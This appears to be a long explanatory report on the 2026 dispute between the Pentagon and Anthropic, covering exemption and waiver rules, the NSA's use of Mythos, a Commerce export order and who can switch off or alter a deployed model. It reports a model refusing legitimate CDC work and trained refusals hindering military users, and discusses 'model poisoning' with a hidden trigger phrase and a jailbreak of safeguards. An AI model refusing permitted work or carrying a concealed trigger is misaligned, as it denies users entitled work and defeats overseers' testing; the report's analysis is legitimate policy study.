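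- **Other mission-critical applications.** This is broad enough to cover most important uses that do not fit the other three.

Every exception is subject to "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight", but Trump did not define either or say who should provide the oversight. A waiver can last at most one year. He did not say whether it can be renewed, so an agency head could arguably grant a new one each year.

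The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and technology adviser and national security adviser within 30 days of granting it. The words "without designee" mean that the head cannot delegate the report, which makes it harder to blame a subordinate if the waiver causes problems. The two advisers have no formal veto, though an agency head would probably not ignore an objection from the White House. Section 3(b) does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

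| | Davies's memo, 6 March | NSPM-11, 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| What may continue | Use of an Anthropic product for one activity | A contract or subcontract with the company |
| Who decides | The Pentagon's chief information officer | The head of the agency |
| Ground | Mission-critical, direct support of operations, no viable alternative | The relationship is necessary for national security |
| Maximum length | None reported | One year |
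| Who must be told | No outside notice reported | Two White House advisers, in writing, within 30 days |

A Pentagon unit could in principle need both an exemption from Davies and a waiver from Hegseth. The exemption would let it keep running Claude, but Hegseth could still end the supply contract. The waiver would save the contract but would not, by itself, lift the removal order. Because Hegseth outranks Davies, a unit with his support would in practice probably get her approval too.

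### How a cyber unit would fare under each test

A hypothetical Pentagon cyber unit uses Claude to read the code of software on a classified network, find security flaws and rank them for repair. In June 2026 the unit tries the only other model approved for that network, which misses a third of the flaws that Claude finds. On 1 July the unit's command asks for an exception.

Under Davies's test, the unit could probably show that its work is mission-critical, especially if the network carries orders to forces in combat. Direct support is less certain, because Davies might regard the search for flaws as maintenance. The unit's biggest problem is that the other model finds two thirds of the flaws and human reviewers could slowly look for the rest. Davies could fairly call that a viable alternative and refuse the exemption. If she had not answered by 29 September, the Pentagon-wide deadline,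 the unit would have to stop using Claude.

The unit has a much better chance of a waiver under NSPM-11, assuming Hegseth has set up a waiver process. He could treat the work as an operational imperative, and the missed flaws would strongly support that. More cautiously, he could approve only test and evaluation, so the unit could keep comparing the two models without relying on Claude for repairs. If he signed the waiver on 15 July, his written report would be due by 14 August. The waiver could run until 15 July 2027, more than nine months past the removal deadline.

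### Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE

Earlier American bans on suspect technology handled exceptions very differently. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, because it feared the Russian government could exploit them. Under Binding Operational Directive 17-01, agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 days to write a removal plan and 90 days to start carrying it out. The plans had to cover replacements and foreseeable difficulties, but the directive included no procedure for an agency to apply to keep the software.

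That December, Congress went further and banned Kaspersky's products throughout the federal government from 1 October 2018, again without a waiver (section 1634 of the defence authorization act for 2018).

Homeland Security could do without exemptions partly because its directive was narrow. It excluded Kaspersky's threat intelligence and training services, Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, and national security systems, which are outside the department's authority. The Pentagon could not take the same approach with Claude, because Claude was running on national security systems and had reached the Pentagon mainly inside other companies' products. Antivirus software was also far easier to replace, since several companies sold good substitutes and few people had built their daily work around one brand.

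Section 889 of the next year's defence authorization act is a closer parallel. It covers telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and some products from three other Chinese manufacturers. Agencies could not buy the equipment after 13 August 2019. From 13 August 2020 they could not contract with a company that used it as a substantial part of any system, even if it did so only in work unrelated to the government. Congress gave agencies one year to comply and contractors two, while Davies gave both 180 days.

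The law allowed two kinds of waiver. An agency head could give a company a single waiver lasting up to two years beyond the relevant deadline. The company had to provide a "compelling justification" for needing more time, a full account of where the equipment was in its supply chain, and a plan to phase it out. The agency head had 30 days to send that account and plan to congressional committees. The director of national intelligence could grant waivers in the interests of national security, with no fixed time limit. The Pentagon received one in August 2020, when the second deadline arrived, and it became public within days.

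A company that asked an agency head for a section 889 waiver was asking for more time to stop using the banned technology, and had to show how it would do so. Davies asked for a plan to manage the risk of continued use, not to end it. Trump set an expiry date but did not require a phase-out plan. Section 889 also let Congress see which companies were struggling to comply and why. Neither of the 2026 texts guarantees Congress that information.

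### Does an exemption undermine the claim of danger?

Letting the most important operations keep Claude is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is too dangerous for military systems. According to Clearinghouse, Anthropic raised the same objection to the phase-out period, telling the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon still required the company to provide Claude while banning other contractors from using it. The inconsistency is greater for an exemption, because it lasts beyond the phase-out period and covers only work that the military must protect from sabotage.

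Judge Lin drew a similar inference from Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and from the government's continued dealings with the company. She wrote that none of this was "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

The Pentagon's reply dates from mid-February, before the designation. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that if the Pentagon cut ties "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". The date makes the argument more credible, because nobody yet had to defend a designation in court. Section 889 also supports it, because Congress clearly feared Chinese espionage and still gave companies extra time, so a waiver doesn't prove that the fear is invented.

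How convincing this is depends on the supposed danger. If Claude might refuse a task or give a bad answer, a unit can check its work, keep a backup and go on using it for a few months. But if Anthropic might deliberately sabotage an operation, the most critical activities are the worst place to keep using Claude. The "catastrophic risks" in Davies's March memo sound much more like sabotage, so the exemption, though sensible policy, fits badly with that memo. It fits the April memo better, because that one dropped the supply-chain label.

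Trump largely avoided this contradiction in NSPM-11, because an agency head ends a contract over the company's conduct and does not have to find its product dangerous. But the need for an orderly withdrawal can't justify all the waivers he allowed, because an agency could use the test-and-evaluation ground to start new work with a company it had otherwise cut off. Justifying that requires a different argument, that some models are too useful, or too important to understand, for the government to ignore. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the ban look more like a way to put pressure on a supplier than a way to protect the government from it.

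### No exemption has become public

As of early December 2026, no exemption granted by Davies and no waiver under NSPM-11 appears to have become public. The closest candidate is the National Security Agency's use of Mythos, which Breaking Defense linked to the waiver clause in June without reporting that anyone had granted a waiver. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official gave another basis for at least part of that use, telling The Economist's defence editor that the agency's testers were authorised through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme.

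The waiver process also seems to have started slowly, if it started at all. Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, agencies that wanted Mythos were still waiting for White House guidance on using it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no exemptions exist. Officials have good reason to keep exemptions secret, since a list of critical tasks for which the military has only one usable model would help an enemy. The Pentagon's statement in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products is somewhat better evidence. If it was accurate, no unit was still running Claude under an exemption from Davies by then. But the statement doesn't cover intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, or rule out a waiver to maintain a relationship with Anthropic for sharing threat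 intelligence.

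## Why did the National Security Agency use an excluded supplier's model?

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's computer networks. It is part of the Pentagon, so Hegseth's measures against Anthropic applied to it. But by mid-April 2026 it was using Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The White House supported this use. Parts of the agency lost access to the model in June because of an order from the Commerce Department.

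### Why software flaws matter to the agency

General Joshua Rudd runs both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. Knowing about a software flaw can help with both defence and attack. Suppose a model reads the code of a common network router and finds that an overlong password lets an outsider take control. The NSA could tell the manufacturer, whose repair would protect the Pentagon's own routers, or keep the flaw secret and use it to enter foreign networks that use the same router. Either way, it needs to find the flaw before an adversary does.

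Models like Mythos speed up the search for software weaknesses by reading large amounts of code and pointing human reviewers to flaws and possible routes of attack, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). In April, Anthropic released the first version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. In June it introduced a successor, Mythos 5, and a public version called Fable 5 with stronger safeguards against misuse.

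Intelligence agencies tested Mythos on the government's classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to Rudd. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official's version is more likely to be accurate, since Warner was repeating a conversation from memory. Finding vulnerabilities that quickly would still explain why the NSA wanted the model.

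It is less clear whether the agency needed this particular model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises a New York Times report, intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, whereas Mythos could run on older ones. The NSA may therefore have depended on Anthropic partly because it lacked enough newer chips. The White House approved $9 billion for new AI chips to relieve the shortage.

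### How the agency's use became public

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two anonymous sources. One of them said the model's use was also spreading within the Pentagon. About 40 organisations had access, but Anthropic had publicly named only 12, and the NSA was not among them. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Officials' later accounts to other news organisations leave little doubt that it was correct.

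Axios did not know what the agency was doing with the model. In early June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the work included cyberattacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. CPO Magazine, which traced the story to the Financial Times, added that the engineers were helping with "certain applications" and that it was unclear whether they took part in operations. Hacking foreign networks would not have broken Anthropic's military policy, which already allowed offensive cyber operations.

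Emil Michael defended the government's interest in Mythos by calling it a "separate national security moment", according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. That fairly describes the model's abilities, but it doesn't address the Pentagon's own complaint, which was about the company. If Anthropic might manipulate its products, it could do so with Mythos as easily as with the Claude models in Maven.

A better defence is that the NSA has to study a powerful hacking tool even if it distrusts the maker, because adversaries may soon have something similar. This is a much stronger justification for testing the model on isolated copies of American systems than for relying on it in operations abroad. Officials defended its use in those operations as necessary. One recently departed official said that shutting down Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance,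 but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article that ran under that title in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### The White House looks for a way around the ban

White House officials were already discussing government use of Mythos with Anthropic when the NSA story broke, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April. Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the next day. By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who called this a way to "save face and bring em back in".

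White House and intelligence officials also pushed for a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA. It would have covered intelligence analysis as well as the search for software flaws, according to another New York Times article, *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Wiles personally approved the arrangement. The draft reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and omitted the phrase "any lawful use", and the White House hoped to use it as a template for other suppliers.

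As written, that clause was broader than the surveillance limit Hegseth had refused in February, because it covered all processing of Americans' data, not just mass surveillance. It may have been easier for the NSA to accept because the agency focuses on foreign targets, though foreigners' messages often include Americans' replies. Wiles's approval suggests that the White House did not share Hegseth's view that a supplier must never set such terms. Pentagon leaders still insisted that Anthropic sign the same provisions as its competitors.

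### Civilian agencies ask for Mythos

Civilian agencies had more trouble getting the model than the NSA did, even though their legal position was stronger because Judge Lin had suspended Trump's government-wide order in March. In April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told colleagues that officials were discussing safeguards for "potentially releasing a modified version". But the White House budget office, where Barbaccia works, said it planned no policy changes on access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026).

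Some agencies sought exceptions because they did not want to be bound by "what was effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon", according to a source in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Most agencies were still waiting in early June. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter, who mostly blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said many agencies' technology chiefs "are arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. Another said the office had told them nothing about it. Anthropic had held briefings for these officials in May.

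A fourth source cautioned that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency must confirm each flaw the model reports and decide how to respond, and some agencies were better prepared for that work than others. The source added that the cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access.

The clearest example of the confusion was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. Anthropic did not include CISA in its first group of Mythos Preview users. When the agency got full access around the second week of June, the White House still had not issued clear rules on how to use the model.

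### The export-control order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export-control law, which requires companies to get a licence before sending certain sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or share them with people who were not US citizens. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

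Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the department sends to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular product. This was the first use of such a letter to control access to an AI model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Harvard Law Review blog essay expressed doubt that the export rules covered the models themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

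The government's main stated concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, which hosts Claude for the Pentagon, was among the companies that had raised security problems with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5.

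Officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance", because the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available.

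### What cut off the NSA

A week later, on 19 June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos. The news became public on 23 and 24 June, with different explanations. Defense One attributed the loss to the export controls, while a Nextgov/FCW headline placed it "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute".

The export order is a much better explanation than the supply-chain designation, which had been in force since March. The NSA had used Mythos for at least two months despite that designation. Defense One's source also said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. An export order that named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would leave those versions available, but a ban on Anthropic as a supplier would have covered them too.

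The dispute may still have contributed indirectly. The NSA's contract was unfinished, and if it had been signed, somebody might have arranged an exception before the order went out. It is also unclear why there was a week's delay after Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling Mythos 5 for everyone. The agency may have been slow to tell its analysts, or its copy may have run under a separate arrangement.

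Anthropic, not Lutnick, turned the model off. The company might in theory have kept serving the NSA, because the order restricted access by foreigners and the agency requires its staff to be US citizens. But Anthropic had only hours to respond and risked criminal penalties, and some of the employees who ran its systems could no longer access the models. It also publicly opposed the order and asked for the models back.

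David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI adviser, blamed Amodei. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak and "Dario refused". A person briefed on the conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been willing to discuss the problem. Even on Sacks's account, the dispute was about safeguards on a public product, not what the NSA could do with Mythos, and Anthropic had not refused the agency anything.

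The Pentagon had justified excluding Anthropic partly on the grounds that the company might deny it a model at a critical moment. In June the NSA did lose a model it was using, but because of an order from the Commerce Department, and NSA officials had no part in the decision. Replacing Anthropic with a more obliging supplier would not have removed this risk, since Commerce could send the same kind of letter to that company. The episode does not rule out that Anthropic would withdraw a model from the military over a mission it opposed.

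### How access came back

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. He told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The list is not public, so it is unclear whether it named the NSA or when the agency's analysts regained the model.

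Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had agreed by 1 July to lift the controls on both models. The episode lasted less than three weeks, and the government never explained publicly what had changed. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* pointed out that the June letter did little to settle whether export controls were a suitable tool.

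### Lutnick and Michael disagree

In early September Lutnick, who had threatened Anthropic with prosecution, told Axios that the company was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

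Michael was right about the law, since the FASCSA designation was still in force and Lutnick had no power over it. But their positions are hard to reconcile as government policy, because Lutnick trusted Anthropic to distribute one of the world's most capable hacking tools while Michael considered the company too risky for a defence contractor's office software.

Contractors had been getting conflicting instructions from the Pentagon too. The Air Force ordered them to finish removing Anthropic's products by 1 September, but a month later, in August, it told them to "stand by" and that they did not have to remove the products for the time being. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and the overall ban absolute. Michael's own position had not changed. He had answered "not at the Department of War" in May when a reporter asked whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour.

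### Does the NSA still use Mythos?

The last detailed public account dates from mid-August, when officials told The New York Times that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's network defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for intelligence analysis or writing code. The classified contract was meant to include intelligence analysis, so it had probably not taken effect in the form its supporters wanted.

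As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that the NSA still uses Mythos, or that it has stopped. The Pentagon's October statement that it no longer used Anthropic's products should cover the agency. But officials had been measuring the phase-out by counting the systems that once ran the government version of Claude, and that count might not have included an experiment with Mythos. No report has identified Cyber Command as a separate user, though it probably at least saw the results because it shares a commander with the NSA.

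The legal authority is just as uncertain. Project Glasswing explains why Anthropic gave the NSA the model, but a company's access programme cannot override a Pentagon order. The agency could perhaps rely on the phase-out period until 29 September, although that period was meant to give units time to stop using Anthropic's models, not to start using a new one. Use after that date would seem to need an exemption from the Pentagon's chief information officer, and possibly a waiver under NSPM-11. An experiment on American networks would fit the waiver's "test and evaluation" ground. A continuing search for ways into Chinese or Russian networks would be harder to describe as experimental, and would fit better under "operational imperatives".

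## Can a supplier switch off or change a model the military relies on?

A supplier can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June after the Commerce Department restricted access to it. But the Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks that Anthropic could not reach, so the company had no technical means of disabling it in the middle of a military operation, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had warned it might do. Anthropic's influence came more slowly, through new versions of Claude. The company decides how each one behaves, and a military that wants better models has to keep accepting them.

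### Three ways to run a model

When a model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can stop answering requests, move customers to a newer version, keep copies of what they type or block certain requests. A contract can forbid most of this, but the customer cannot inspect the servers and largely has to trust the supplier. Governments can use this control too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the June order as the government using export law to make Anthropic cut off its most powerful models.

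Claude reached the Pentagon through a government-only cloud run by another company. Its supplier, Anthropic, can't read requests or reach the running copy there. The power to interrupt the service lies instead with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud host, which could turn off the machines, and Palantir, the integrator, which could remove the model from its software.

AWS and Google each own at least 10% of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. That gives AWS an interest in Anthropic's success, but it would be a poor reason to cut off the Pentagon, a major cloud customer.

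An agency can also keep the model's weights on its own machines, which leaves the supplier no technical way to withdraw the model. The supplier could claim that the licence had ended and go to court, but the model would keep running in the meantime. For this arrangement, the agency needs enough suitable chips and engineers who can run the model, and the supplier has to trust the agency with weights that a thief could copy.

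An agency that holds a model's weights does not automatically have the right to change them. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can modify military AI systems itself only if its contractors grant it the relevant intellectual property rights. The Pentagon published a guide in August 2025 to help its contracting officers obtain those rights, and within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic.

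| | Supplier's servers | Government-only cloud run by another company | Government machines holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw the service | Supplier | Cloud host or integrator; the supplier can withhold later versions | Government; the supplier can only dispute the licence or withhold later versions |
| Who can replace the version | Supplier | Host or integrator, with the government's approval | Government, if it has another version |
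| Who can read the traffic | Supplier | Government, and possibly the host or integrator | Government |
| Who can add filters | Supplier or customer | Host, integrator or government | Government |
| Where a refusal can come from | Supplier's filters or the model's training | Local filters or the model's training | Government's filters or the model's training |

Contracts can mix these arrangements, and a supplier's control depends more on who may change the software than on who owns the data center. For example, OpenAI's right to update its own safety software in the Pentagon's cloud gives it more day-to-day control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude.

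### Where a restriction can sit

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Removing a restriction takes a different kind of work in each layer.

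Suppose an officer asks a model to list the weak points in a harbour's defences. If only the contract forbids this, the officer still gets an answer, because a contract doesn't change how the software works. If the supplier finds out, it can object or end the agreement.

A filter is a separate program that checks the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the officer, and can block either one. Whoever runs the filter can usually loosen it or turn it off quickly, without changing the model.

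A trained refusal is part of the model itself. During training, the supplier gives the model examples of requests it should decline and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it declines similar ones. The resulting tendency is spread across the same weights that let the model write sentences and answer questions, so there is no separate line forbidding a request that someone could find and delete.

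Deleting a contract clause doesn't change the refusals trained into a model. If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms on 27 February, the copy of Claude on the classified network would still have declined the same requests the next day. An any-lawful-use clause lets the military ask for anything legal, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. To change what the model refuses, the supplier would have to train a new version, and the Pentagon would have to test it.

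One partial remedy is for the integrator to add a standing instruction telling the model that it works for authorised military analysts, which often reduces unnecessary refusals. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model on examples of the answers they want. But retraining can damage other abilities, so the retrained model needs testing, as a new version from the supplier would. Testers also have to look for vague or incomplete answers, which are much easier to miss than outright refusals.

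The two disputed limits on Claude, covering mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, were contractual. Even without them, Claude Gov, the national security version, might have declined such requests because of its training, but it is unclear how often.

The commercial version of Claude refused to do some legitimate work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government repeatedly cited the incident in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. But Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the model's limits were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with the fix. The incident is good evidence that refusals can get in the way of a government customer's work, but it does little to support a claim of sabotage.

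### Freezing a version

A Claude model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a new one that Anthropic has trained. The Pentagon could therefore keep a version that worked well and turn down every later one, which engineers call pinning. Pinning protects users from unexpected changes, such as a new refusal or a different date format, that could break workflows built around the model.

But a frozen model becomes outdated. It will lack information about a missile that entered service after its training unless someone includes that information with each request. If an adversary discovers a phrase that tricks the model, that phrase will keep working. Meanwhile, other militaries will be using better models. Pinning is therefore very useful during an operation but a poor plan over several years.

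The effect of a supplier's change to a model depends heavily on where the model runs. In an imaginary operation from 1 March to 30 April, a naval command uses version 4 of a model to sort 10,000 intercepted radio messages a day into urgent and routine. The supplier has announced that it will retire version 4 on 1 April and replace it with version 5. Version 5 is better at translation, but it will not process 2% of the messages, mostly ones that discuss explosives.

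If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the command loses version 4 on 1 April, halfway through the operation. The supplier's system might then send requests to version 5, which would decline 200 messages a day. Reading them by hand, at three minutes each, would take ten hours a day. Those messages are also more likely than most to be important. If the sorting software files every unanswered message as routine, the command might not notice the problem until it missed a warning.

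In a government-only cloud, the host can keep running version 4 after 1 April, and the command can finish the operation with it. The main danger is that the licence for version 4 also ends that day. The host would then have to either break its agreement with the supplier or leave the command without the model. A contract can prevent this by letting the government finish an operation on the old version, or by requiring both versions to be available for a few months.

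The government could keep version 4 running on its own machines for as long as the hardware lasted. If it also had version 5 and the right to modify it, its engineers could try to train away the refusals after the operation. The command would have been safer in all three arrangements if it had tested version 5 on a week of old messages in February.

### What Michael feared and what Anthropic swore

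Michael wrote in his March memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during combat if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He said the model might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

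In a sworn declaration on 17 March he went further, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered three days later in a filing quoted by *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He wrote that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to influence military operations in any other way. Once Anthropic hands the model over, he said, it cannot access, alter or shut down the running copy. He compared a model to a cake in a restaurant. Once it is served, the chef can't change the recipe and has to bake another.

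A running copy also cannot drift in the way Michael described, because its weights do not change with use. He may have been thinking of the real problem that an unchanged model performs worse as its training data goes out of date. But Anthropic doesn't cause that problem by adding data, and withholding new versions makes it worse.

In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the running model "is not DoW's true concern". They now cited "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic might secretly train a harmful behaviour into a future version before delivering it.

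Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had an interest in giving this account, but it is convincing because the Pentagon controls the networks and could have checked it. The Pentagon had begun an audit of its existing Anthropic software for "malicious or unintended" intrusions, and it never told Lin that it had found any. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic repeated to the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch".

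The fear of poisoning is harder to dismiss. Before approving a new version, the Pentagon and the cloud hosts give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with the answers people would give. These tests should catch a model that often refuses to discuss targets, but they could miss one that behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular rare phrase, because testers would include that phrase only by luck. This risk applies to any supplier, however, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to hide such a trigger.

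### What the courts made of it

Lin found that Michael's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected if asked. She treated the shut-off risk as conceded. She pointed out that the government decides when to install a new model and had offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. She added that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update if they wanted to.

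The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the need for new versions, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). That fairly describes the drawback of pinning. Lin's answer, that the Pentagon can decline any new version, works well for one operation but not for a military that expects to use AI for decades.

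A model trained to refuse certain requests doesn't shut down when it refuses one. It goes on answering others, and a user can reword the question or do the task by hand. The majority was less careful about this distinction. Judge Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A refusal could still be disastrous if the request concerned an incoming missile, but a command can plan for occasional refusals much more easily than for a total loss of service.

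AFPI's phrase "operational uncertainty" describes the worry better, because commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do. But the two limits on Claude were written down and everyone involved knew about them, so they caused less uncertainty than an undisclosed behavior in the model would.

Anthropic argued in its brief that Hegseth should have considered narrower steps, including "operational controls", before excluding the company. Such controls could include pinning a tested version of a model, running it alongside its successor and keeping the right to switch back. These measures would have dealt with most of the risk from new versions, but they would not have helped if Anthropic had stopped supplying its models.

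### A design for keeping control

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, March 2026) uses the dispute as an example of "supplier boundary control", the risk that a company's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a military can actually decide to do. The company needs no bad motive. In that respect, the paper's argument is closer to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning than to Michael's memo, which presented Anthropic as hostile.

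A supplier can build its policies into the model or its terms of service, or change the model in an update. The customer's fear of losing access can by itself give the supplier bargaining power. The supplier can also leave the customer unable to find out why the model refused or altered something. Over time, officers may come to expect only what the model does well, so that military habits follow the supplier's preferences.

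In the Claude case, Anthropic could not surprise the Pentagon with an update. Losing access was a much more serious worry, since the Pentagon had no replacement ready.

Wei and Shu want the state to have "decision sovereignty", which they divide into six kinds of control. The state should decide which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when versions change, where the limits on use lie, what the system records, and who gives final approval. They don't think it is enough for a person to approve every strike, because an officer cannot choose an option that the model has already left out.

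They propose a system with six layers:

1. An input layer labels each piece of data with its source and reliability.
2. One or more models, which the military can replace, produce summaries, warnings or options.
3. A layer owned by the state chooses the model for each task, converts the answers to a common format and switches to a fallback if a model fails.
4. A review layer applies the state's own restrictions and sends difficult cases to people.
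5. An authorisation layer prevents any serious action until a designated person or institution approves it.
6. An audit layer records the model, version, prompt and human decisions, so that staff can investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version.

In the naval example, the state's layer would detect that version 5 had returned no answer for 200 messages. It could send them to another approved model or straight to an officer instead of filing them as routine. The audit records would show when the refusals began. Wei and Shu also want every system to have a "degraded mode", a planned way of working with fewer tools. For the naval command, that might mean having ten people trained to sort the most important radio channels by hand.

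Wei and Shu count control over refusals as part of sovereignty, but the design's outer layer cannot remove refusals trained into a model. It can only pass a refused request to another model, which may have had similar training. A common format also doesn't make different models equally accurate, so each replacement would still need the slow checking that the Pentagon had to do when it removed Claude.

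Someone also has to build the state's layer, the software that routes requests and applies the rules. In Maven, Palantir already connects the models to the military's data and lets users switch between them. If Palantir also owned this layer, the Pentagon would depend less on Anthropic but more on Palantir. Wei and Shu avoid this by requiring the state to own it, but they do not show that a defence ministry could build and maintain it at a reasonable cost.

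Nobody has yet tested the design in the field. Wei and Shu call their argument "conceptual rather than experimental" and report no prototype, so nobody knows how much delay the extra layers would add or how many errors they would catch. They base the design on a system called the "Energetic Paradigm" but withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, so other researchers can't check whether it works as described. One of the paper's two listed affiliations is an institute named after that system, which gives at least one author a reason to promote it.

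The paper's most useful proposal, which does not depend on the design, is that a military should ask before buying a system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In February 2026, Maven's work could have continued only in part without Claude. The platform could still have shown drone video, marked possible targets and passed orders to weapons, but analysts would have lost the tools that read and summarised their reports.

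## What happened when other suppliers limited military use?

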